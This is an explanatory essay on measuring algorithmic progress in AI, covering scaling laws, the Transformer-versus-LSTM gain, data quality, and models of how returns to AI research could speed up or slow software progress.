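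The other three fields have neither game trees nor Elo ratings. In weather forecasting, for example, doubling a model's resolution in three dimensions takes eight times the computation, which is polynomial growth. For three-day forecasts, a power law fits the errors almost as well as the logarithmic curve that Thompson and colleagues emphasise. Grace notes that doubling a chess program's speed can look like slowing, steady or accelerating progress, depending on whether one counts plies, Elo points or positions. In chess, the pattern therefore probably reflects both the game tree and the scale used to measure progress.

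Neither explains why each doubling adds fewer Elo points at high budgets. One likely reason is that chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe. The closer two engines get to perfect play, the fewer games either can win, even if one still searches much further ahead. With a few minutes per move on a modern computer, the best engines already draw most of their games from the normal starting position.

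Developers start test games from unbalanced openings, with each engine playing both sides, because more games end in draws from the normal starting position. In such tests, Stockfish 17, released in September 2024, gained up to 46 rating points over the previous major version. Stockfish 18 followed in January 2026. The same improvements would produce much smaller rating gains in games from the normal starting position.

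## What made neural networks cheaper to train?

Training a neural network is also a search, for good weights rather than good moves. Theorists have proved that finding the best weights is NP-hard even for tiny networks. Yet developers train networks with hundreds of billions of weights, and since 2012 they have greatly reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

### Why a three-node network is hard to train

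In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with n inputs and only three nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs and switches on if the sum is above a threshold. Two nodes receive the inputs, and the third uses their outputs to compute the network's output. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds gives the right output on every training example.

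The proof is easiest to follow if the output node is on only when both of the other nodes are on. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two teams so that no group of friends ends up entirely on one team. With many overlapping groups, this is NP-complete. The teacher can turn it into a training problem with one input per pupil. The output must be on when every input is zero, off when only one pupil's input is one, and on when the inputs for one group of friends are one and the rest are zero.

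For each pupil alone, at least one of the two lower nodes has to be off, and the pupil joins that node's team. If a whole group joined the same team, each member's weight would be negative enough to switch that node off on its own, so the whole group would switch it off too, and the output would be off when it has to be on. Weights that fit every example therefore give the teacher a valid split, and the teacher can also turn any valid split into weights that fit.

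Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns fitting examples perfectly with a network that has no spare nodes, when the examples may encode a hard puzzle. Language model developers need good predictions, not the best possible weights, and ordinary text doesn't encode such puzzles. They also use far larger networks than the theorem considers, which makes training easier. Blum and Rivest described a case where switching to a more powerful network has this effect.

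Gradient descent, a standard training method, repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that it can fit almost any set of examples perfectly if a two-layer network is wide enough. But the width their proof requires grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, reaching around 10^18 nodes for a thousand examples. Real networks train well at far smaller sizes, and theorists can't fully explain why.

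### Loss and scaling exponents

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI considered the usual analysis of growth rates impractical for deep learning, because the solutions are approximate and nobody has a clear measure of how difficult a task is. Researchers rely instead on patterns they have measured.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p were always 15 percent, the loss would be 1.9. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the pretrained model will be.

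For a given training method, the loss usually follows a curve of the form

L = E + A·C^(−a),

where C is the number of operations used in training. E is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor can't know which name comes after "My sister is called", so some loss always remains. E is a genuine lower bound for a particular collection of text, whatever the network, but nobody can calculate it exactly. Researchers estimate it by extending the curve. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite estimates for web text from 1.68 to 2.01 and use 1.9 themselves.

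The scaling exponent, a, determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as computation increases. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern language model. With that exponent, using ten times as much computation removes 19 percent of the reducible loss, and removing half of it takes about 1,700 times as much computation. The exponent describes what one known method achieves. Unlike E, it is not a lower bound, and no theorem prevents another method from having a larger exponent.

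### Compute-equivalent gain

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an example in which an old training method needs three times as much computation as a new one to reach the same loss. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is therefore 3.

Suppose the old method has exponent a₁ and the new one has exponent a₂. With a budget of C, the old method reaches a reducible loss of A₁·C^(−a₁). The new method reaches the same loss with a budget D when

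A₂·D^(−a₂) = A₁·C^(−a₁), which gives D = (A₂/A₁)^(1/a₂) · C^(a₁/a₂).

The gain is C/D, which equals a constant times C^(1 − a₁/a₂). If a₁ and a₂ are equal, the gain is a constant factor that doesn't depend on C. If a₁/a₂ is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so every tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 1.6.

An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the computing budget. Suppose the new method in this example breaks even with the old one at 10^16 operations. It is then 2.5 times as efficient at 10^18 and 16 times as efficient at 10^22, but less efficient below 10^16. A researcher who tested it only on small networks might reject it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing could therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

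### Early estimates for images and text

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to train a network to label photographs as accurately as AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The 2019 network, EfficientNet, made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many operations.

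The measured gain depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) show a much larger effect in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. The computation needed to reach 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but for 88 percent it appeared to halve every 0.7 months. That would be roughly a 250,000-fold gain in a year. The shortage of models with such high accuracy explains this figure better than real progress does.

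Operation counts also leave out savings from faster kernels, cheaper cloud computing and better use of chips. In one contest, entrants cut the cost of training an image network to a fixed accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, only partly through better algorithms.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to published results from hundreds of language models. They assumed that developers' efficiency in using both parameters and data improved at a steady rate. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Over the same period, developers increased the computation they used by a factor of about ten million.

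### Putting old parts into a new network

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small modern network with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer part | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier normalisation | Keeps numbers in a stable range before each layer uses them | 1.87-fold |
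| AdamW optimiser | Decides how much to change each weight | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the network where each token is in the text | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms the numbers within a layer | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine schedule | Gradually makes the changes to the weights smaller | Under 1.05-fold |

The gains also overlap. The separate gains from four changes made since 2017 multiply to a 3.55-fold saving in compute, but reversing all four together increased the compute needed only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than an original Model T because its parts don't fit together. Testing one change at a time can therefore make each change look more important than it is.

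All the changes tested, including the move away from the main type of language model used before 2017, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain at this small scale. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes that could not be tested brought the total to 76-fold, still about 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

The older network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a text in order and keeps what it needs in a fixed-size memory. A Transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers.

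The LSTMs had a scaling exponent of 0.067, compared with 0.093 for the modern Transformers. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much computation with an LSTM and 1,700 times as much with a Transformer. The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the budget. The fitted curves give a gain of 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss, 29-fold at a lower one, and about 77-fold at the budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer.

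By contrast, the four newer parts barely changed the exponent, which was 0.089 for transformers with the old parts. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to it, so these improvements behave like constant factors.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide computation between network size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with the same computation, a network twice as large can be trained on only half as much text. In 2020 an OpenAI team that included Jared Kaplan advised using most of any increase in computation to enlarge the network. With ten times the computation, developers following this rule would make the network 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text.

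In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that with ten times as much computation, a model's size and the amount of training text should each grow roughly 3.2 times. Their Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text. It outperformed Gopher with about the same amount of computation. The old rule was nearly right for the small networks the OpenAI team had tested, but it became more wasteful as the amount of computation grew.

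Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | With a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | Gain grows |
| Rebalancing size and text | 3.7-fold | Gain grows |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6-fold | Little change |
| Total | 3,360-fold | |

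The move to Transformers and the rebalancing together account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The historical estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times that total. Better data, which the table leaves out, might explain part of the difference.

These results are evidence against the claim that progress came mainly from constant factors. The largest gain behaves like a better exponent and grows with scale, just as replacing insertion sort with merge sort saves more time on longer lists. Both types of network had to predict the same text, so the gain didn't come from changing the problem. But the Transformer is still a heuristic, because no theorem guarantees its advantage or establishes how far the curves continue.

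The gain depends heavily on the compute budget. For a budget of only 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over a decade.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

The experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, the research group Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. That version gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations, which seemed to explain the whole historical estimate. The latest version uses a smaller compute budget and revised curves, and gives 3,360-fold. The change is a sign of how uncertain such extrapolations are.

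A small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated total gain. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain in both cases, so the estimate of their share is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

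The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little comparable work on LSTMs. An older optimiser long seemed inherently worse than Adam (the basis of AdamW) for training Transformers, until other researchers found settings that closed most of the gap. However, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. The OpenAI team found in 2020 that LSTMs keep up with Transformers early in a passage and fall behind later, so longer passages would probably have favoured the Transformers.

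The standard model of progress assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the evidence against this model as conclusive. That description is fair for the scales that Gundlach and colleagues tested, where the two curves clearly have different slopes. But it is too strong for the size of the gain in 2023, because nobody has measured that gain by training an LSTM on a 2023 budget.

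Scale-dependence also makes it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. If people sort longer lists every year, merge sort's lead over insertion sort grows even if nobody improves merge sort. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain of a mixture-of-experts Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year because budgets grow. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the gain stays at twofold. An estimate that uses an old reference model can therefore show rapid progress in years when nobody finds a better method.

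### Better data

Epoch AI gives another reason to doubt that new algorithms explain most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar designs, but they appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would imply a millionfold difference in efficiency. Epoch AI relies on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) for the case that better data explains much of the difference. Millidge argues that developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do.

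Some of this gain comes from computation that the usual count leaves out. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's BERT model, kept 97 percent of the original's performance and took only 3 percent as much computation to train. But it learned from BERT's outputs, so somebody had to train BERT first. Synthetic data has a similar problem when a larger model writes it.

Patel and Han (2026) ran the best experiment on data, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published method of building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of method and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, while updating the method gave a 3.7-fold gain.

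The data improved largely through selection. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, developers started with a far larger crawl of the web and used a trained classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest algorithmic change. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same text, so they couldn't detect the effect of better data. Together, the experiments suggest that the Transformer was the main advance of the late 2010s and that data mattered more afterwards, at least for small models.

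Patel and Han concluded that the gains from data and methods were mostly independent, because adding the two effects explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. However, the gains seem to overlap when measured in computation. Independent gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold, but changing both data and methods produced a gain of only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

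It is also unclear how well the result applies to the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small network has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one may learn more from a huge collection of mixed quality than from a small selected one. They also think many newer methods were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. For example, a change that stops a run from failing on 100,000 chips may save no compute on a small network.

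How training collections rank also depends on the test. Networks trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and patents, scored lower than those trained on the 2019 web pages. The benchmarks mostly asked multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a test of legal writing might have ranked the two collections differently. To the extent that developers select text that resembles their tests, better data fits the sceptics' description of progress as a change to the problem. Such text makes high scores easier to reach but does not necessarily give the network a better way of learning from text in general.

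### Bias in the historical estimates

Whitfill (2025) raises a different objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The 22,000-fold estimate depends on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In reality, methods differ between developers, who choose how much data and computation to use after seeing how well their own methods work.

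This could bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, a statistical model attributes improvements from the methods to the data. If developers with weaker methods compensate by using more data, the model overestimates the methods' contribution. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year could appear as 16.5 percent or 93 percent, depending on the pattern.

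Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. The exponent for the effect of extra data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but about 0.04 in the historical estimate. If data helps much more than the lower exponent implies, better methods must have contributed less. As a first pass, Whitfill calculates that the rate of progress is overstated about ninefold. Because gains compound, dividing the rate by nine would shrink a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold.

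Such a drastic correction is hard to reconcile with the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found a nearly eightfold gain over LSTMs even with tiny networks, and they avoided this bias by choosing the budgets themselves. Whitfill also cautions that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the paper that gives the historical estimate attributes the difference to the size of the models in its data. But a smaller correction is plausible, and it would bring the historical estimate closer to 3,360-fold.

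### The pace in 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates suggest faster progress but are no more precise. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three earlier estimates, all around 3- to 4-fold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about 6-fold a year. They combined scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so they could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks.

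One study compared three generations of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing power. Models within a generation share the same data and methods, so any difference in their capability should come from computation. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time computation increased by a factor of e (about 2.7). Better software added another 0.297 units a year, the same gain as increasing computation by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

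The uncertainty range is 1- to 50-fold, mostly because the estimates differ between Llama generations. The first two give 5- and 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, a difference that Ho, Denain and colleagues couldn't explain. They also had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale, so they assumed that gains were the same at every scale.

Epoch AI's best guess is that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike most older estimates, this one includes improvements made after pretraining, such as training models to reason at length before answering. Researchers have estimated that on some benchmarks this reasoning training improved results about as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining computation would, although each answer then takes more computation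 to produce.

Loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest progress in pretraining has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of the evaluation group METR examine the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

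Larger budgets alone probably can't explain this. On a fixed scaling curve, loss falls seven times as fast only if the annual growth factor for computation rises to at least its seventh power, so 4-fold annual growth would have to become more than 16,000-fold. The scaling exponent may have improved, or the training text may have become more similar to OpenAI's code. The change could also look larger than it was if several small models came out before a few large ones.

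In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates of its training budgets had usually been too high. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

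Kaplan's account makes it less likely that recent progress came mainly from running older scale-dependent methods with ever more computation. Epoch AI had already noticed that capabilities were improving without much growth in training computation, and thought better data was the more likely reason. Millidge saw signs that new algorithms were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024, including DeepSeek's form of attention, which needs less computation, and the new Muon optimiser. No public experiment has yet separated these sources of progress at the scale of the largest models.

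## What do complexity bounds imply for the returns to AI research?

Past gains alone don't show how long gains can continue or how much effort they will take. A forecaster also needs to know how much total improvement is still possible and how much each extra unit of research effort will add. A complexity bound can limit the total improvement on a fixed task, but it doesn't determine how much each unit of effort will add.

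Two problems from earlier sections show the difference between how much improvement a complexity bound allows and how quickly that improvement comes. Researchers took the maximum subarray problem from O(n³) to O(n) in about five years, after which no better growth rate was possible. They lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication only slightly between 1990 and August 2026, although the lower bound allowed a much larger reduction. OpenAI's models then achieved the rest of that reduction by early October, with the lower bound unchanged.

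Suppose AI software could become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it is now. If its efficiency grew sixfold a year, as one estimate for language models suggests, it would reach that limit in about 5.1 years (log 10,000 / log 6). Because gains multiply, a limit ten times higher would take only 1.3 more years to reach. The limit would eventually end rapid progress, but it might not slow progress before then.

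### A growth law for research

The usual model of the slope comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain growth in productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. If A is the efficiency of the software and I is the research effort at a given time, then

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to find improvements as software gets better, and θ is a constant.

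The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. If λ is 1, each doubling of cumulative research effort eventually doubles efficiency r times, so efficiency quadruples when r is 2 and rises by 41 percent when r is one half. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if a field's efficiency doubles every year and its research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

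### When AI does the research

If AI systems do all the research, better software also increases research effort. Suppose that effort is proportional to A and that λ is 1. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the AI workforce four times as productive. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the more productive workforce finishes it in half the time. If r is one half, the workforce becomes only 1.41 times as productive, so the next doubling takes 1.41 times as long. Naam's rule that designing a mind of level N takes N² units of work corresponds to an r of one half.

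Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's names for these two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much automating AI research would speed up software progress. They imagine that a company replaces each of its AI researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its supply of computers stays fixed. In their central case, software had been doubling every three months and automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling after automation takes about 11 days.

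They also assume that doubling the AI workforce speeds up progress by only 23 percent, or a factor of 2^0.3, because the systems duplicate work and share computers for experiments. Each doubling of software then multiplies the time needed for the next by 2^(0.3(1/r − 1)). The table follows this rule with constant r and no ceiling.

| Gain in software | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000-fold | 11 months | 3.8 months | 2.5 months |
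| About 1 million-fold | 8.5 years | 7.5 months | 3.3 months |
| About 1 trillion-fold | 550 years | 15 months | 3.7 months |

When r is 2, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinitely good software after 3.8 months. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, and a ceiling is one possible reason. When r is one half, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before, but the first thousandfold gain still arrives in under a year, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. Automating research could therefore have a large effect even if r is below 1.

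### Estimates of r in five fields

Erdil and colleagues had detailed data for only one program, the chess engine Stockfish. They converted its rating gains since 2013 into savings in computation and measured effort by the number of test games its developers ran. This gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Simply dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4. From these data we can be reasonably confident that testing sped up progress, but not that r is below 1.

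For each of four other fields, they had a single figure for the rate of progress and counted the people who published papers in it each year. The last column of the table follows from their simple estimates of r.

| Field | Median r | 90% range | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 9 months | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 11 months | 18 months |
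| SAT solving | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 2 years | 8 years |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years |

Computer vision improved much faster than SAT solving but has a lower r, because its research community grew so much faster. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of high returns unless someone also measures the research effort that produced it.

The ranges understate the uncertainty because they are only valid if the growth law is right and counting authors is a good way to measure effort. Erdil and colleagues stress that they couldn't test either assumption with so little data. Even with 66 years of data on the whole US economy, they couldn't confirm statistically that research effort affected productivity. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to weak data and models.

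The figure for SAT is especially uncertain. Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with Moore's law to get a doubling every two years. But Grace found that SAT solvers in competitions improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year. If the number of authors grew at the same rate in both cases, Grace's figures imply an r of about 0.6 to 1.7.

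### Do harder problems have lower returns?

The estimates of r are not consistently lower in fields with more severe complexity bounds, as they should be if the bounds determined the slope. SAT is NP-complete and has the highest median, while linear programming, which has polynomial-time algorithms, has the lowest of the four fields other than chess. The estimate for Stockfish is lower still, and solving chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time. However, the ranges overlap too much to support any ranking, and five fields would be too few even if they didn't.

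Integer and linear programming are a closer comparison, since many of the same companies develop software for both. Between 2001 and 2020, software improvements made solvers about 50 times faster on integer programs and 9 times faster on linear ones. If research effort on the two grew at the same rate, r was about 1.8 times as high for integer programming, the NP-hard problem. This is probably because its solvers had more unnecessary search to remove.

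Once the upper and lower bounds for a problem match, r is zero for the worst-case growth rate but can remain well above zero for actual running time. None of the five estimates measures worst-case growth rates, so they can't show how r changes as an algorithm approaches a known bound. To find out, researchers would need records of effort and running time for problems such as sorting, from before and after the bounds met.

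### From computer vision to AI research

In an earlier Forethought paper from 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r for AI research might be high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden started with the estimate for computer vision, which they considered the best available, and adjusted it in several steps.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count more capable AI as well as cheaper AI | 2.8 |
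| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Stop the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Stop the growth in the size of training runs | 1.7 |
| Allow for easier discoveries running out by 2030 | 1.2 |

They treat values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, with about a 60 percent chance that r is above 1 when full automation begins. A single judgment can move their central estimate below 1. The estimate would be 0.6 without the adjustment for more capable AI, and about 2.1 without the adjustment for the size of training runs.

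That first adjustment depends on how the model measures software. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers, so they have to decide how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. They got different answers from small machine learning experiments and from studies of human productivity, and chose a figure in between. A separate estimate that counts only reductions in the computing power needed to run the AI gives an r of about 1 to 2, so the conclusion that r could be above 1 doesn't depend entirely on this choice.

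Their simulations give about a 60 percent chance that AI research automated in this way would fit at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In 2025 Ege Erdil, who led the work on the five fields, and Matthew Barnett doubted that such an acceleration would last for more than about a tenfold gain in algorithms.

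### How far away are the limits?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that when AI can first take over AI research, software will be between 10^6 and 10^16 times less efficient than the best possible. They assume that software and computing power together grow tenfold a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take 6 to 16 years.

They start with the human brain. If it performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a person performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. They suppose that training an AI to do the same research as a person will take 10^28 operations, which would make human learning 10,000 times as efficient. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of 100 to a million times.

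They then list reasons why learning could be more efficient still.

| Source of further gains | Possible factor |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3–10 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Building on the differences between people | 3–10 |
| Better learning rules | 3–30 |
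| Better coordination | 3–10 |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden lower the high estimate to 10^10, partly because some of the gains may overlap. The largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla rule for language models to the brain, though nobody knows whether the rule applies there. The brain has about 10^14 connections but may take in only 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years.

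None of this uses a complexity bound, and it is hard to see where one would apply. AI research isn't a fixed, well-defined problem that a theorist could analyse, and the estimate allows the training data, the learning method and the way the systems work together to change. The bound on matrix multiplication limits only one operation inside the network, and a better learning rule might need fewer matrix products. There must be some limit, since no software could make a pocket calculator do the work of a leading scientist, but we can only guess where it is.

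How r falls as software approaches its limit matters as much as the limit itself. Davidson and Houlden assume that r drops by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10^11 times the current level, r falls below 1 after about a 70-fold gain, which is a sixth of the distance on a logarithmic scale. Progress then slows, although software could still improve more than a billionfold. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until software was close to the limit, progress would keep accelerating for most of the way. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumption could easily be wrong in either direction.

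### When better software needs bigger computers

All these calculations hold computing power fixed, but measurements of past progress come from a period when computing budgets were growing rapidly. That growth by itself increased the gains from scale-dependent improvements, so an estimate of r that attributes the whole gain to research will be too high for a future in which budgets stop growing.

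Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms use figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments to show how much efficiency gains can depend on growing compute budgets. With the growing budgets of 2017 to 2025, language model training became about 21,400 times as efficient. At a constant 10^18 operations, the gain would have been only 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7.

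This reduction is close to the one Davidson and Houlden had already made to account for the size of training runs, when they lowered r from 3 to 1.7. They based theirs on OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, compared with 9 months in the broader estimate for computer vision. But the reduction may still be too small, because almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers. Without that discovery, progress at a fixed budget would have been far slower.

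Larger compute budgets also make good methods easier to find. According to the notes, even a badly written Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at 2026 budgets, because its advantage at that scale is so large. Other methods look good in small tests but fail in large ones. An automated laboratory with a fixed supply of computers could therefore generate ideas faster than it could test them at large scale.

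But scale-dependence can also be a reason to expect faster progress. If each increase in computing power opens up a new set of useful methods, the rate of discovery at past budgets is a poor guide to what AI researchers would find at much larger ones. According to the notes, research with training runs of 10^32 operations might turn up many algorithms that nobody could have noticed at 10^27. This is possible, but the evidence is mostly by analogy, such as the fact that human brains are much more capable than smaller primate brains of similar design.

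Epoch AI's newsletter also finds considerations on both sides. Earlier estimates of r for language models assumed that software improved threefold a year, while the newsletter's best guess is tenfold. Since r depends on growth rates, this change roughly doubles it (log 10 / log 3 is 2.1). The dependence on larger training runs lowers r by an unknown amount. On balance, the newsletter judges that these considerations make a runaway improvement in software less likely, but it still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year.

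Better data could make software progress less dependent on computing power, because automated researchers might write better training tasks without larger training runs. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data has been the larger source of recent gains, at least for small models. But gains from data can also depend on scale. Forethought's notes cite a study in which filtering the training text helped when training used little compute and hurt when it used a lot.

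The same question affects attempts to slow AI. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year at that size, then after five years developers could train a model under the cap that would have needed 243 times as much computation at the start. If most improvements help only larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer. A policy that let training runs grow but tried to hold back algorithmic progress would be harder to enforce, because larger runs would make the better methods more obvious.

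### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR published more direct evidence on 5 November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

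This is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research in practice. It also counts against the strongest form of the bottleneck argument, in which extra research labour adds almost nothing unless computing power grows with it. But it doesn't show whether r is above 1. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, a tenfold increase in research labour makes progress about twice as fast (10^0.3) whatever the value of r, and r determines whether the pace then keeps rising as the software improves.

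To estimate r from Anthropic's experience, outsiders would need to know how much research labour its AI systems added and how much its computing power grew over the same period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster.

METR's finding does not show how much further algorithms can improve. Anthropic's models could have improved at the same pace whether its methods were a thousand or a trillion times less efficient than the best possible. If there were room for a 10,000-fold improvement, software gains of sixfold a year would reach the limit in about 5.1 years. If the pace doubled to sixfold every six months, or 36-fold a year, they would reach it in about 2.6 years.
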